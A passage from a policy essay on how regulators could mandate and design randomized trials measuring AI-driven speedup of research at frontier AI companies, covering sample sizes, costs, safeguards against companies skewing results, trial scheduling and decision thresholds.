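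We can calculate how much extra effort on the no-AI tasks would explain the result. If AI had no effect, developers would have had to finish those tasks in 16% less time than usual to make work with AI look 19% slower (1/1.19 is 0.84), which is possible. If AI saved 20% of their time, as they believed, they would have had to finish the no-AI tasks in a third less time than usual. It is hard to believe that people paid by the hour kept that up for weeks. A mandated trial should include the same calculation, so that a regulator can see how large a difference in effort would change its decision.

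### Reducing and measuring the effect of observation

A company can reduce the effect of observation by using completion times its systems already record. It should also keep individual results away from managers, because a researcher who expects a slow no-AI task to appear in a performance review has a good reason to rush it.

The guidelines recommend measuring effort directly by recording active and idle time and counting revisions and requests to the AI. A large difference in idle time would be a warning, though not proof, that people in one arm were trying harder. The company could also compare the AI arm's times with those for similar tasks in the months before the trial. If people suddenly became 10% faster with the same tools, the trial probably changed their behaviour. This check doesn't work for the no-AI arm, because most staff at an AI company have no recent record of working without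 AI.

The evaluator could also randomize the observation by recording the screens of a random half of the people in each arm and using only ordinary system data for the rest. A speedup factor of 1.3 with recording and 1.6 without would mean that recording was affecting the two arms differently. But according to the guidelines, detecting a difference between two effects requires about four times as many participants as detecting one effect, so a single company might have to combine several years of trials to learn much from this. The comparison also wouldn't show the effect of merely knowing about the trial, because everyone would know.

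### What a company gains from a particular answer

A company may want to show investors a high speedup factor and the regulator a low one, and it may be able to do both if the regulator's result is confidential. It could report a factor of 1.4 to the government and publish a survey in which its staff say they are five times as productive. A rule could require companies to state their latest trial result alongside any public claim about research speed. Investors would then see the same number as the regulator, so a misleadingly low result would make the company less attractive to them.

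An imprecise result may suit the company as well as a low one. Suppose a limit applies only if the whole 95% interval is above a factor of 2, and the company's estimate is 2.5. With four hundred tasks as varied as those in the opening example, the interval would run from about 2.2 to 2.9, so the limit would apply. With forty tasks, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 3.8, so the company would avoid the limit. It could do this just by running a small trial, without lying or altering any data.

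This is why a law can't just forbid false results. Many choices that look reasonable on their own can move the result in the direction the company prefers:

| What the company does | Likely effect on the factor | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Closes or exempts the tasks on which AI helps most | Lower | An outsider draws tasks from the list on an unannounced date |
| Gives the AI arm fewer agents or little training | Lower | The AI arm's tools match those in ordinary work |
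| Gives the AI arm special coaching | Higher | The same parity rule applies to training and support |
| Runs the trial just before a better model arrives | Lower | The regulator sets the timing |
| Takes difficult no-AI tasks out of the trial as "urgent" | Lower | Every task stays in its assigned arm, and the company reports all exemptions |
| Stops when the running result looks good | Either | The plan fixes the size, and only the outsider sees early results |
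| Runs several trials or analyses and submits one | Either | The company registers every trial before it starts, and an independent analyst does the main analysis |

### Keeping the choices out of the company's hands

The outside evaluator should control the random assignment as well as the draw of tasks, and should reveal each assignment only after the company has fixed the task, the person who will do it and the test for completion. Under the guidelines, researchers should record the software, the random seed, the time of the assignment and who carried it out. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so an inspector who has it can reproduce the list of assignments and see whether anyone changed the original.

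Tool parity is harder to check. The guidelines suggest defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI on more than 80% of tasks. A company could pass this test by having everyone ask the AI one trivial question per task. The evaluator should instead compare each person's AI use during the trial, including how many agents they ran at once, with their use in the preceding months. The evaluator should compare training in the same way. During its 2025 trial, METR watched developers' recordings and occasionally emailed them tips on using Cursor. This was a sensible way to test the AI fairly, but a company that wanted the trial to show a large benefit could give participants full-time coaching that its other staff never get.

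Trials on live work need exemptions, since nobody should have to fix a failing training run without the best available tools. But if managers decide which no-AI tasks are urgent, they will tend to choose the ones that are going badly. In an emergency, the company should let the researcher use AI, keep the task in the no-AI arm for the main analysis, and send the evaluator the reason the same day. The evaluator could then easily see an unusual number of emergencies in one arm.

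A company can improve its chance of passing by choosing when to stop the trial. Suppose the law sets a limit at a factor of 2, and the company's true factor is exactly 2. If the regulator checks the estimate once, at the end, the company has a 50% chance of falling below the limit. If the company can check at four evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the estimate is below 2, its chance of passing rises to 73%. With ten checks it rises to 82%. These figures assume that chance errors on the log scale are equally likely to be positive or negative. Withholding the results from the company until the trial ends prevents it from stopping on a favorable estimate.

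The guidelines recommend setting rules before the trial begins for when it can be paused or stopped. A law could, for example, allow a company to stop early because of a security incident or because too many people had dropped out. The evaluator would still have to report the data collected up to that point.

Running several trials and reporting only one has a similar effect. A company that ran three separate forty-task trials, each with a true factor of 1.5, and submitted the lowest result would typically report about 1.25. A rule that covered only the official trial would miss this, because the company could label the other two trials as pilots. Registration should therefore cover any randomized comparison of AI assistance that the company starts on its own research, including pilots.

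An independent analyst should receive the raw records and carry out the registered analysis. A second analyst would also be worth paying for. The guidelines cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that when other researchers reanalysed the same data in a different but reasonable way, 74% reached the same overall conclusion but only 34% got closely matching numbers. A legal limit depends on the number, so if one reasonable analysis gives a factor of 1.8 and another gives 2.1, the regulator should know this before deciding whether the company has exceeded a limit of 2.

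Finally, inspectors should check a random sample of task records against system logs. Suppose a trial has 400 tasks of equal length, and someone has halved the recorded times of 20 of the 200 no-AI tasks. This would reduce a true factor of 1.5 to about 1.43. An inspector who checked 40 tasks at random would have an 88% chance of picking at least one altered record. If the logs were reliable and the penalty was large, the company would therefore be taking a large risk for a small change in the result.

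### What a statute could take from the 2026 guidelines

Mostly independent researchers wrote *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which contains 33 guidelines adapted from fields such as medicine and economics. They intend it partly as a basis for formal standards. Several of its requirements are specific enough for an inspector to check, so a statute or the regulations under it could adopt them with few changes:

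- The company deposits its full plan before collecting any data, and records and explains every later change.
- The plan names one primary outcome and says how large an effect would matter in practice.
- Staff answer questions about their experience and attitudes before they learn their assignment.
- The people who grade the work don't know which arm it came from, and their agreement with one another reaches a stated minimum.
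- The final report says who controlled the design, the analysis and the decision to publish, and who paid for them.
- The report covers harms as well as benefits, such as lost skills or excessive reliance on AI.

Other guidelines would need changes. Under the data-sharing guideline, researchers should put the study materials and participants' data, with names removed, in a public repository. A secure deposit with the regulator would suit an AI company better, because it would protect trade secrets as well as participants whom colleagues might recognise from their tasks alone. But outside researchers could no longer check the work freely.

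Under the guideline on interfaces, both arms should use the same screen, with the AI features switched off in one. This is practical for a code editor, but many AI agents have no equivalent without the AI. Some of the other advice in the guidelines, such as explaining results in a form that suits policymakers, is useful to a researcher but too vague to enforce by law.

The guidelines set out four levels of transparency. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second they share the materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the code runs and produces the published results, and that the plan was registered before data collection. At the fourth, others test whether the finding holds up by repeating the analysis, analysing the data differently or running a new study. A statute should require at least the third level, because disclosure alone leaves the regulator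 relying on the company's account. Using a second analyst would meet part of the fourth level. A full replication would require another trial. The next scheduled round could partly serve as one, although the AI would have changed by then.

The 33 guidelines acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them produces better studies, and warn that smaller research teams may struggle with the cost. A frontier developer can afford the paperwork. But the guidelines also note that a transparent study with serious flaws "transparently produces the wrong answer", so a regulator should not treat a completed checklist as evidence that the result is right.

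### What the safeguards cannot fix

The evaluator can hide the assignment from graders and analysts but not from the researchers doing the work. If the researchers quietly put more effort into one arm, the result may be wrong even if every record is accurate. If a manager encouraged this, staff might report it to the evaluator through an anonymous channel. The channel wouldn't help if staff had guessed what their employer wanted without being told.

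A company can also change its ordinary work before a trial. If it restricts the use of agents for three months, the AI arm will have the same weak tools as everyone else, and the parity check won't detect the change. Companies have a reason not to do this, because if AI really doubles the speed of research, a company that gives it up for three months will fall far behind a competitor that doesn't. Changes that barely slow research are more worrying, such as asking teams to stop recording the small tasks on which AI helps most.

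The outside evaluator may not be fully independent either. It needs the company's help to understand the code, the tracker and the logs, and it may hope to be hired again. The regulator should choose the evaluator and pay it from a fee charged to all the companies covered, so that no company can replace an evaluator whose results it dislikes. Even then, few people may understand frontier AI research well enough to do the job, and many of them will have worked for one of these companies or hope to.

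## Sizing, pricing and scheduling the trial while the tools change

Even if nobody distorts a trial, it can be too small to answer the regulator's question, or so slow that the company replaces the AI before the results are in. Adding tasks helps make the trial large enough but often makes it take longer.

### How many tasks a trial needs

The number of tasks depends on how much task times vary and how small an effect the regulator wants to detect. For a trial that compares the logarithms of task times in two equal arms, it is

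*N* = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

Here *N* is the total number of tasks in both arms, σ is the standard deviation of log task time within each arm, and δ is the logarithm of the speedup factor. The difference between the arms' averages has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. To be statistically significant, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because chance moves the estimate up or down, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for the trial to have 80% statistical power, meaning it would detect the effect 80% of the time. That makes δ equal to 2.8 × 2σ/√*N*, which rearranges to the formula. A regulator that wanted 90% power would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and need about a third more tasks.

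METR's 2025 trial provides a value for σ. Becker and colleagues had times for 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, and their 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. This interval is 0.31 wide on the log scale, which implies a standard error of 0.31/3.92 = 0.079. Dividing by √(1/136 + 1/110) = 0.128 gives a σ of about 0.62. Roughly two thirds of tasks therefore took between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as the regression would predict from the developer's forecast.

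With this σ, the formula gives the following numbers, rounded up to make two equal arms:

| What the trial has to show | δ | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.1 is a real speedup | 0.095 | 1,328 |
| A factor of 1.25 is a real speedup | 0.223 | 244 |
| A factor of 1.5 is a real speedup | 0.405 | 74 |
| A factor of 2 is a real speedup | 0.693 | 26 |
| A factor of 2 is above a limit of 1.5 | 0.288 | 146 |
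| A factor of 2 is above a limit of 1.8 | 0.105 | 1,086 |

A trial can detect a large speedup with relatively few tasks, but it may need many more to show which side of a legal limit the speedup falls on. Showing that a speedup factor of 2 is above 1.8 takes about forty times as many tasks as showing that it is above 1. Halving the distance to the limit on the log scale quadruples the number of tasks. With a limit of 1.9, the trial would need about 4,600 tasks, and if the true factor were exactly at the limit, no trial would be large enough.

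Nobody knows the true factor in advance, so a rule could specify the precision of the estimate instead. About 180 tasks would give a 95% interval that runs from the estimate divided by 1.2 to the estimate multiplied by 1.2. Replacing 1.2 with 1.1 would take about 650 tasks. A company could then plan the trial without guessing the result, and couldn't avoid an unwelcome conclusion by running a tiny trial.

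### Why the real number is usually higher

METR's σ would have been larger without the developers' forecasts. A forecast that correlates at 0.6 with the actual time accounts for 36% of the variance. If the correlation is about the same for log times, a company that skipped the forecasts would need 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as many tasks, or about 230 instead of 146. Asking for a forecast takes a few minutes, so it is probably the easiest way to make a trial more precise.

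METR's second trial suggests that 0.62 may be too low elsewhere. It covered more than 800 tasks, and the widths of the intervals for its two groups of developers together imply a σ of about 0.8. The newer and more varied projects may have made task times harder to predict, or METR may have calculated the intervals differently. A σ of 0.82 would increase every number in the table by 75%. No published trial gives a σ for month-long research projects.

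The evaluator can deal with this by calculating the spread of task times halfway through the trial, without looking at which arm each task is in, and adding tasks if the spread is larger than expected. The evaluator never sees the estimated speedup, so nobody can use this check to stop the trial when the estimate suits them.

A regulator that measures total hours needs a larger trial than one that measures the time a typical task takes, because a few long tasks can make up most of the total. If all tasks had the same forecast time and the actual times followed a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.62, comparing total hours would require 22% more tasks than comparing typical times. If the forecasts ranged from an hour to a month, it would require many more.

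Leakage also makes an effect harder to detect. If a share *c* of AI's benefit reaches the comparison arm, the trial needs 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many tasks. That is 1.2 times as many with 10% leakage, 2 times with 30% and 4 times with 50%. Detecting a 1.25-fold effect would then take roughly 300, 500 or 970 tasks, respectively.

This multiplier applies when the question is whether AI has any effect. Leakage can do far more damage when the question is whether the effect exceeds a legal limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5 and the true factor is 2. With 30% leakage, the trial would measure 1.62, which is so close to the limit that showing the company is over it would take about 1,900 tasks, instead of the 146 needed without leakage. If the evaluator knew the amount of leakage and corrected for it, about 300 tasks would be enough. With 50% leakage, the trial would measure 1.41, which is below the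 limit, so without a correction, adding tasks would only make the regulator more confident of the wrong answer.

### Why extra tasks cannot replace extra people

Randomizing people or teams makes a trial less precise, because the tenth task from a fast researcher adds less information than the first task from someone new. To make up for this, the company has to multiply the number of tasks by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

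where *m* is the number of tasks each person or team does and ρ is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between people or teams. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the trial has to tell a factor of 2 from a limit of 1.5:

| Tasks per person | Multiplier | Total tasks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 146 | 146 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 205 | 41 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 312 | 26 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 900 | 18 |
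| 100 | 10.9 | 1,600 | 16 |

The trial needs at least 15 people, however many tasks each person does, because 146 × 0.1 is 14.6. Distinguishing 2 from 1.8 would take at least 109 people.

A ρ of 0.1 may be pessimistic for individual researchers. Becker and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the forecasts, knowing which developer did a task explained very little more of the variation. A slow developer presumably forecasts longer times, so the forecast already accounts for much of the difference between developers. ρ could be higher for teams, since their members share the same code and slow tests.

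Randomizing tasks within each person removes differences in general speed, because a fast researcher is fast in both arms. It doesn't remove differences in how much AI helps each person, such as those that TFD estimated from METR's second trial. If the logarithm of the speedup factor had a standard deviation of 0.2 between researchers, the interval from a 16-person trial would extend at least about 10% either side of the estimate, however many tasks each person did. Distinguishing a speedup factor of 2 from one of 1.8 would take at least 29 people.

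This limit applies when the participants are a sample from a larger group. If all of a company's researchers take part and the regulator wants to know only about them, there is no larger group to generalise to, and only the number of tasks matters. A company should therefore involve as many researchers as it can, with a few tasks each.

### What the lost work costs

The trial's main burden on the company is the extra time spent on tasks done without AI. If a task takes *L* hours without AI and the speedup factor is *s*, each task in the comparison arm takes *L*(1 − 1/*s*) hours longer than it would with AI. In a trial of 146 eight-hour tasks with a speedup factor of 2, the 73 tasks in the comparison arm each take four extra hours, so the company loses 292 hours. If the tasks are month-long projects of 160 hours, it loses 5,840 hours.

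The table prices these hours at $150 each, the rate METR paid developers in 2025. Researchers at a frontier developer probably cost their employer several times as much, which would raise the cost of the trial in proportion.

| What the trial has to show, if the true factor is 2 | Tasks | Work lost, 8-hour tasks | Work lost, 160-hour projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the work | 26 | 52 hours ($7,800) | 1,040 hours ($156,000) |
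| The factor is above 1.5 | 146 | 292 hours ($44,000) | 5,840 hours ($876,000) |
| The factor is above 1.8 | 1,086 | 2,172 hours ($326,000) | 43,440 hours ($6.5 million) |

Day-long tasks are therefore affordable even for a demanding question. Month-long projects are affordable only for an easy one, and a shortage of staff also limits them. 146 such projects, including those in the AI arm, would occupy 120 researchers for about a month, but 1,086 would occupy them for almost seven months.

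The company can lose less work by making the comparison arm smaller. If it assigns one task in three to be done without AI, it needs 164 tasks instead of 146 for the same precision, but only 55 of them are in the comparison arm. The lost work falls from 292 hours to 220. Researchers may also be more willing to join if they know they can use AI on two tasks out of three.

Meetings and paperwork can take more time than the lost work. In METR's 2025 trial, each developer spent up to five hours on calls, surveys and drawing up task lists. With the same overhead per person, 146 researchers doing one task each would spend up to 730 hours on it, two and a half times the lost work, while 30 researchers doing five tasks each would spend at most 150 hours. A company would have to weigh the time saved against the advantage of having more people. It could also shorten the calls and surveys, because its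 staff already know the tools and an outside evaluator would draw up the task list.

METR paid participants a modest sum, about $74,000 for their time on tasks plus at most $12,000 for overhead. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings, which they say was 29% of the time developers spent on tasks, so the total was about 490 hours, paid at $150 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of METR's staff, who designed the trial, reviewed the recordings and analysed the results.

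An hourly rate also leaves out the cost of delay. Each month-long project in the comparison arm would finish two weeks late. That hardly matters for a side project, but it could matter a great deal if a training run depended on the result and the company had already reserved the computers. The company could ask to exclude its most urgent projects, but then the trial would not measure the effect of AI assistance on the work its next model most depends on.

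### The biology trial as a guide to cost and time

No AI developer has published the cost of a randomized trial on its own research, but the cost of one large trial of AI assistance in biology has been published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with the latest AI models. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

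The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post on METR's website by a researcher who helped run it. Designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants took much longer than the eight weeks in the laboratory. The researcher describes most of the costs as fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. The researcher sees a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations well, as a bigger obstacle than money.

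An AI developer would have to give outside evaluators secure access to its systems and find people who can judge research without knowing which arm it came from, though it wouldn't need to equip a biology laboratory or recruit strangers. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts on new research are also likely to be substantially harder than trials with novices on established procedures. For a first trial at one company, $1.9 million is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude. It is over forty times the $44,000 of work lost on 146 day-long tasks, so cutting the number of tasks would save little. For month-long projects, the lost work and the administration would cost similar amounts.

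The biology trial also shows that a carefully planned trial can be too small. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence of three tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed the sequence, a total of nine people. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

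Expert forecasts would not have prevented this, since biologists and experienced forecasters in a companion study predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, also far too high. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or more time for participants to finish. A regulator should be just as doubtful of a company's guess at how many month-long projects will finish on time, and should ask for a pilot before setting the trial's size.

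Measuring partial progress gave Hong and colleagues more information than counting successes. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A company testing AI on long projects could do the same by agreeing on several intermediate results for each project before random assignment. The evaluator could then compare how far the two arms got, even if few projects finished.

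The researchers also lost 25 of their 153 participants (16%), who left early or missed too many sessions. A company that expected to lose the same share of its tasks would have to start with 174 to end up with 146. The extra tasks would not correct any bias if the losses were concentrated in one arm.

### When the AI changes during the trial

Four frontier models came out during the biology trial, according to the METR post. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in August. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to whatever AI was available that summer, including models that participants could use only for the last few weeks.

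Paskov and colleagues point out that such an update need not bias the comparison if it reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same time, but the result no longer describes any single model. If a company's AI arm uses a model with a speedup factor of 1.5 for the first half of the tasks and one with a factor of 2 for the second half, the trial will give a factor of about 1.73.

Keeping the same model throughout would avoid this, but in a long trial the AI arm would end up with worse tools than the rest of the company, and researchers might refuse to continue. The evaluator could instead record the model used for each task and estimate a separate factor for each period. With two equal periods, each estimate would use half the tasks, so its interval would be about 40% wider on the log scale.

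A short trial leaves less time for anything to change. If 146 researchers each did one eight-hour task, they could finish within a week, provided the evaluator had prepared everything beforehand.

Publication also takes time. METR's first paper came out in July 2025, about four months after developers did most of the tasks. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. A regulator doesn't need a polished paper and could require the main result within a few weeks of the trial's end, which would be practical if the analyst had written and tested the analysis code by then.

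### How fast a result goes out of date

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer from METR's first trial wrote that anyone still citing the trial's result three months later would be making a mistake. That was a guess, but there are now forecasts of how fast uplift is growing.

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tracks the speedup factor for coding inside the leading AI companies. It projects the gain over working without AI, which is the factor minus 1, so a factor of 1.5 is a gain of 0.5. In the group's update for the second quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate was that the gain doubles every five months. If that is right, a factor of 1.5 becomes 2 after five months and 3 after ten.

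The evidence for that rate is weak. It comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported speedup factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, the gain doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because the later model was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys also used different measures, a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent in the first and a geometric mean in the second. Kokotajlo acknowledges that staff probably overestimate their speedup, but argues that the growth rate would still be about right unless the overestimate also grew.

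Because the exaggeration may have grown, the table includes a much slower rate as well. It shows what a measured factor of 1.5 would become:

| Age of the result | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

With 400 tasks and a σ of 0.62, the 95% interval around 1.5 would be 1.3 to 1.7. In all three columns, the true factor is above that interval after six months. A company that spent another six months collecting tasks would get a more precise estimate of a factor that had since changed. At these growth rates, 146 tasks reported in a month would be more useful than 1,086 reported in a year.

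The regulator could adjust an old result using a forecast growth rate, but much of the answer would then depend on the forecast. After twelve months, the adjusted factor could be anything from 2.1 to 6.4, and the regulator could find out which forecast was right only by running a new trial.

### Four possible schedules

Paskov and colleagues quote an interviewee who explained that researchers can't simply rerun a trial on a new model, as they can a benchmark, because they need new participants. A company could reuse the same staff, but they would need new tasks and would have to give up AI again. The METR post on the biology trial suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. It also mentions a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models came out.

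The next table compares these with a yearly trial and with giving each new internal model to teams in random order. It assumes that each of the first two schedules uses 146 eight-hour tasks per trial, that AI doubles the speed of work, and that the evaluator reports two months after the tasks are done. The last row assumes that 60 researchers wait four weeks for a model that would make them 1.25 times as fast. The costs exclude the evaluators.

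| Schedule | Work lost | Age of the latest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial a year | 292 hours a year ($44,000) | 2 to 14 months | Several new models may arrive between trials |
| Two trials a year | 584 hours a year ($88,000) | 2 to 8 months | Staff have to give up AI twice as often |
| Continuous trial, 50 tasks a month | 1,200 hours a year ($180,000) | A few months at most | Each month's estimate is very imprecise |
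| Random order of access to each new model | 1,920 hours per model ($288,000), or almost none if the release was going to be staggered anyway | A few weeks | Measures only the gain from the upgrade |

With the gain doubling every five months, a yearly trial that measured a factor of 1.5 would remain the latest evidence until the true factor was about 4.5. If trials ran twice a year, the next result would arrive when the true factor was about 2.5. The second trial each year costs only another $44,000 in lost work, because the company has already designed the procedures and trained the people.

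Finding evaluators is the larger constraint. If each trial kept four people busy for six months, running two trials a year at each of five companies would take about 20 people with a rare combination of skills. The METR post recommends pooling efforts in dedicated teams, and suggests that AI companies could contribute to a common fund or that government AI institutes could run the trials. A shared team would also learn from each round, which would probably keep the five companies from each repeating the same early mistakes.

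A continuous trial spreads the work evenly over the year, so nobody has to organise a large event. It doesn't make the data more precise. If the true factor is 2, a month with 50 tasks would typically give an interval of 1.4 to 2.8. Combining three months of data narrows the interval to between 1.6 and 2.4, but mixes older models with newer ones.

Its main advantage is that several models can share a comparison group. Testing two models in separate trials would take four groups of 73 tasks, or 292 in total. Testing them side by side takes three groups, or 219 tasks, with only one group done without AI. The evaluator must compare each model with no-AI tasks from the same months, since staff, code and the kinds of tasks all change. Reusing last year's comparison group would save more work but would turn the trial into a before-and-after comparison.

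A continuous trial also has no end date, so staff would have to keep doing some tasks without AI indefinitely. At 50 tasks a month, 200 researchers would each have to do about one and a half tasks a year without AI, which seems tolerable. At a company with 30 suitable researchers, each would have to do ten.

With random early access, each of the 60 researchers in the example spends 160 hours on work that would have taken 128 with the new model, which adds up to 1,920 extra hours. Those hours are a loss only if the company could have given everyone the model on the first day.

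The number of teams limits what this design can detect. Suppose a company has 12 teams of ten people, and each person does ten tasks in the four weeks. That makes 100 tasks per team and 1,200 in total. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,200 tasks give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The smallest upgrade the trial could reliably detect is a factor of about 1.28, or slightly more after allowing for the small number of teams. The trial would detect a major new model but could easily miss an ordinary update.

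Waiting four weeks also becomes harder as new models arrive more often. If the company produces a better model every six weeks, the waiting teams will spend four of every six weeks one model behind. A separate lottery for each model would at least keep the same teams from having to wait every time.

### Combining a yearly trial with early access

Random early access can't replace trials that compare work with and without AI, but it can update their results. If a trial in January gives a total factor of 2, and early access shows that two later upgrades each multiply it by 1.22, the estimate for the autumn is 2 × 1.22², or about 3.

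The errors also accumulate with each upgrade. With 146 tasks in January, the interval around an estimate of 2 runs from 1.6 to 2.4. After adding the errors from two upgrades tested on 12 teams each, the interval around an estimate of 3 runs from about 2.2 to 4.1. A third or fourth upgrade would widen it further, so even a company that tests every new model needs to repeat the no-AI trial from time to time.

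Two years between no-AI trials would be too long at Kokotajlo's rate. A yearly trial of about 150 day-long tasks, along with randomized early access to each major internal model, would probably give the regulator the best value. A company that refused to randomize early access could run the no-AI trial twice a year instead.

According to the METR post, running trials at intervals makes sense only if the decision that depends on them is reversible. A regulator can restrict a company's use of an AI model after a trial, but it can't undo the research that the model has already sped up. The regulator should therefore be able to bring the next trial forward. For example, the law could require a new no-AI trial within two months if the factors for the upgrades since the last one multiplied to more than 1.5. At a growth rate of one doubling every five months, a company that started at a factor of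 2 would reach that threshold after five months.

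## Reading the result and weighing other evidence

Suppose a trial finds that AI makes researchers three times as fast at coding and analysis, which used to take up half their working time. By Amdahl's law, they do their work overall 1.5 times as fast. Waiting for computers lowers the speedup further. If a ten-week project consists of six weeks of work and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run, the work shrinks to four weeks and the project takes eight, so it is finished only 1.25 times as fast.

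The figure of 3 would put the company over a legal limit of 2 and the figure of 1.25 would leave it well under, but neither measures how fast the company's models improve.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers can start other projects while they wait, so they needn't lose those four weeks. But the extra projects compete for the same computers. Economic models of research therefore treat computing power for experiments as a second input alongside labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model of this kind to infer the speedup of researchers from the pace of progress.

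AI models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute (the computing power that goes into training them). Let *w* be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If algorithms now improve *a* times as fast and training compute grows as before, the overall pace is

(1 − *w*) + *w*·*a*

times the old one. To double it, *a* has to be 3 if *w* is a half, or 2.5 if *w* is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that algorithms improve only as fast as the square root of the labour speedup. Researchers would have to work nine times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast.

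The same model also works forwards, from a trial's result to the pace of progress:

| Speedup of all research work | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace if *w* is a half | Overall pace if *w* is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |

The threefold speedup on half the work would therefore make overall progress only 11% to 15% faster. Even instant coding and analysis could not make it more than 28% faster. To double the pace, AI would have to make researchers at least six times as fast, which is possible only if it helps with at least about 84% of their work.

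The table shows the pace of progress when the speedup begins. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic's researchers may now need to be about ten times as fast to sustain a doubled pace, though she calls this very uncertain.

The equal weights are also an assumption. If experiments depend more on compute than on labour, a given speedup in labour speeds up research less. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace through extra labour without running short of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, though compute could still limit progress later. He assumes that AI labour caused the doubling, which a trial would help to check.

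### What the developers' thresholds measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for AI-attributable acceleration. As Cotra paraphrases the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

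The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds for AI self-improvement. The lower one applied when a model helped each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. The higher one applied when OpenAI produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of a research team at comparable cost.

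A task trial is most directly relevant to OpenAI's lower threshold, which concerns help to researchers. For thresholds about the pace of progress, a regulator would have to rely on the conversion above and its assumptions. A trial could rule out a doubling more convincingly than it could establish one. If AI made researchers only 1.5 times as fast, it is unlikely to have doubled the pace of progress, whatever the exact weights. But even a ninefold speedup would not prove that progress had doubled, because the company might have used the extra labour on products or on experiments that led nowhere.

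### A rule for deciding when to act

Earlier sections used a limit that applied only if the whole 95% interval was above it. That may sound neutral, but it heavily favours inaction. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm, in which the regulator restricts a company that is below the limit, and *M* the harm of a miss, in which it fails to restrict one that is above. If *p* is the probability that the company is above the limit, acting does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and waiting does *pM*. The regulator should act when

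*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose the limit is a researcher speedup of 4, which corresponds to an overall pace of at least 1.5 in the table above. With 146 tasks and the spread of task times from METR's first trial, the regulator would act at these estimates:

| Harms | Probability needed | Estimate that leads to action |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss | 97.5% | 4.9 |
| They are equally bad | 50% | 4.0 |
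| A miss is 4 times as bad | 20% | 3.7 |
| A miss is 9 times as bad | 10% | 3.5 |

The first row is the rule that the whole interval must be above the limit, and few legislators would deliberately choose its ratio of 39.

The ratio also affects whether a company benefits from running a small trial. With only 40 tasks, the estimate needed in the first row rises from 4.9 to 5.9, so a less precise trial helps the company. In the third row, the estimate needed falls from 3.7 to 3.4, so the company has a reason to run a larger trial.

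These probabilities account only for chance, and they assume that the regulator had no firm view before the trial. Leakage and withheld tasks usually make the estimate too low, so the evaluator should first correct for them as far as possible. The regulator needs a different ratio for each action. Ordering another trial does little harm if the alarm is false, so a 10% probability might justify it. Banning a company from using its best model in research could do a lot of harm, so a ban should require a much higher probability.

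### METR's investigation at Anthropic

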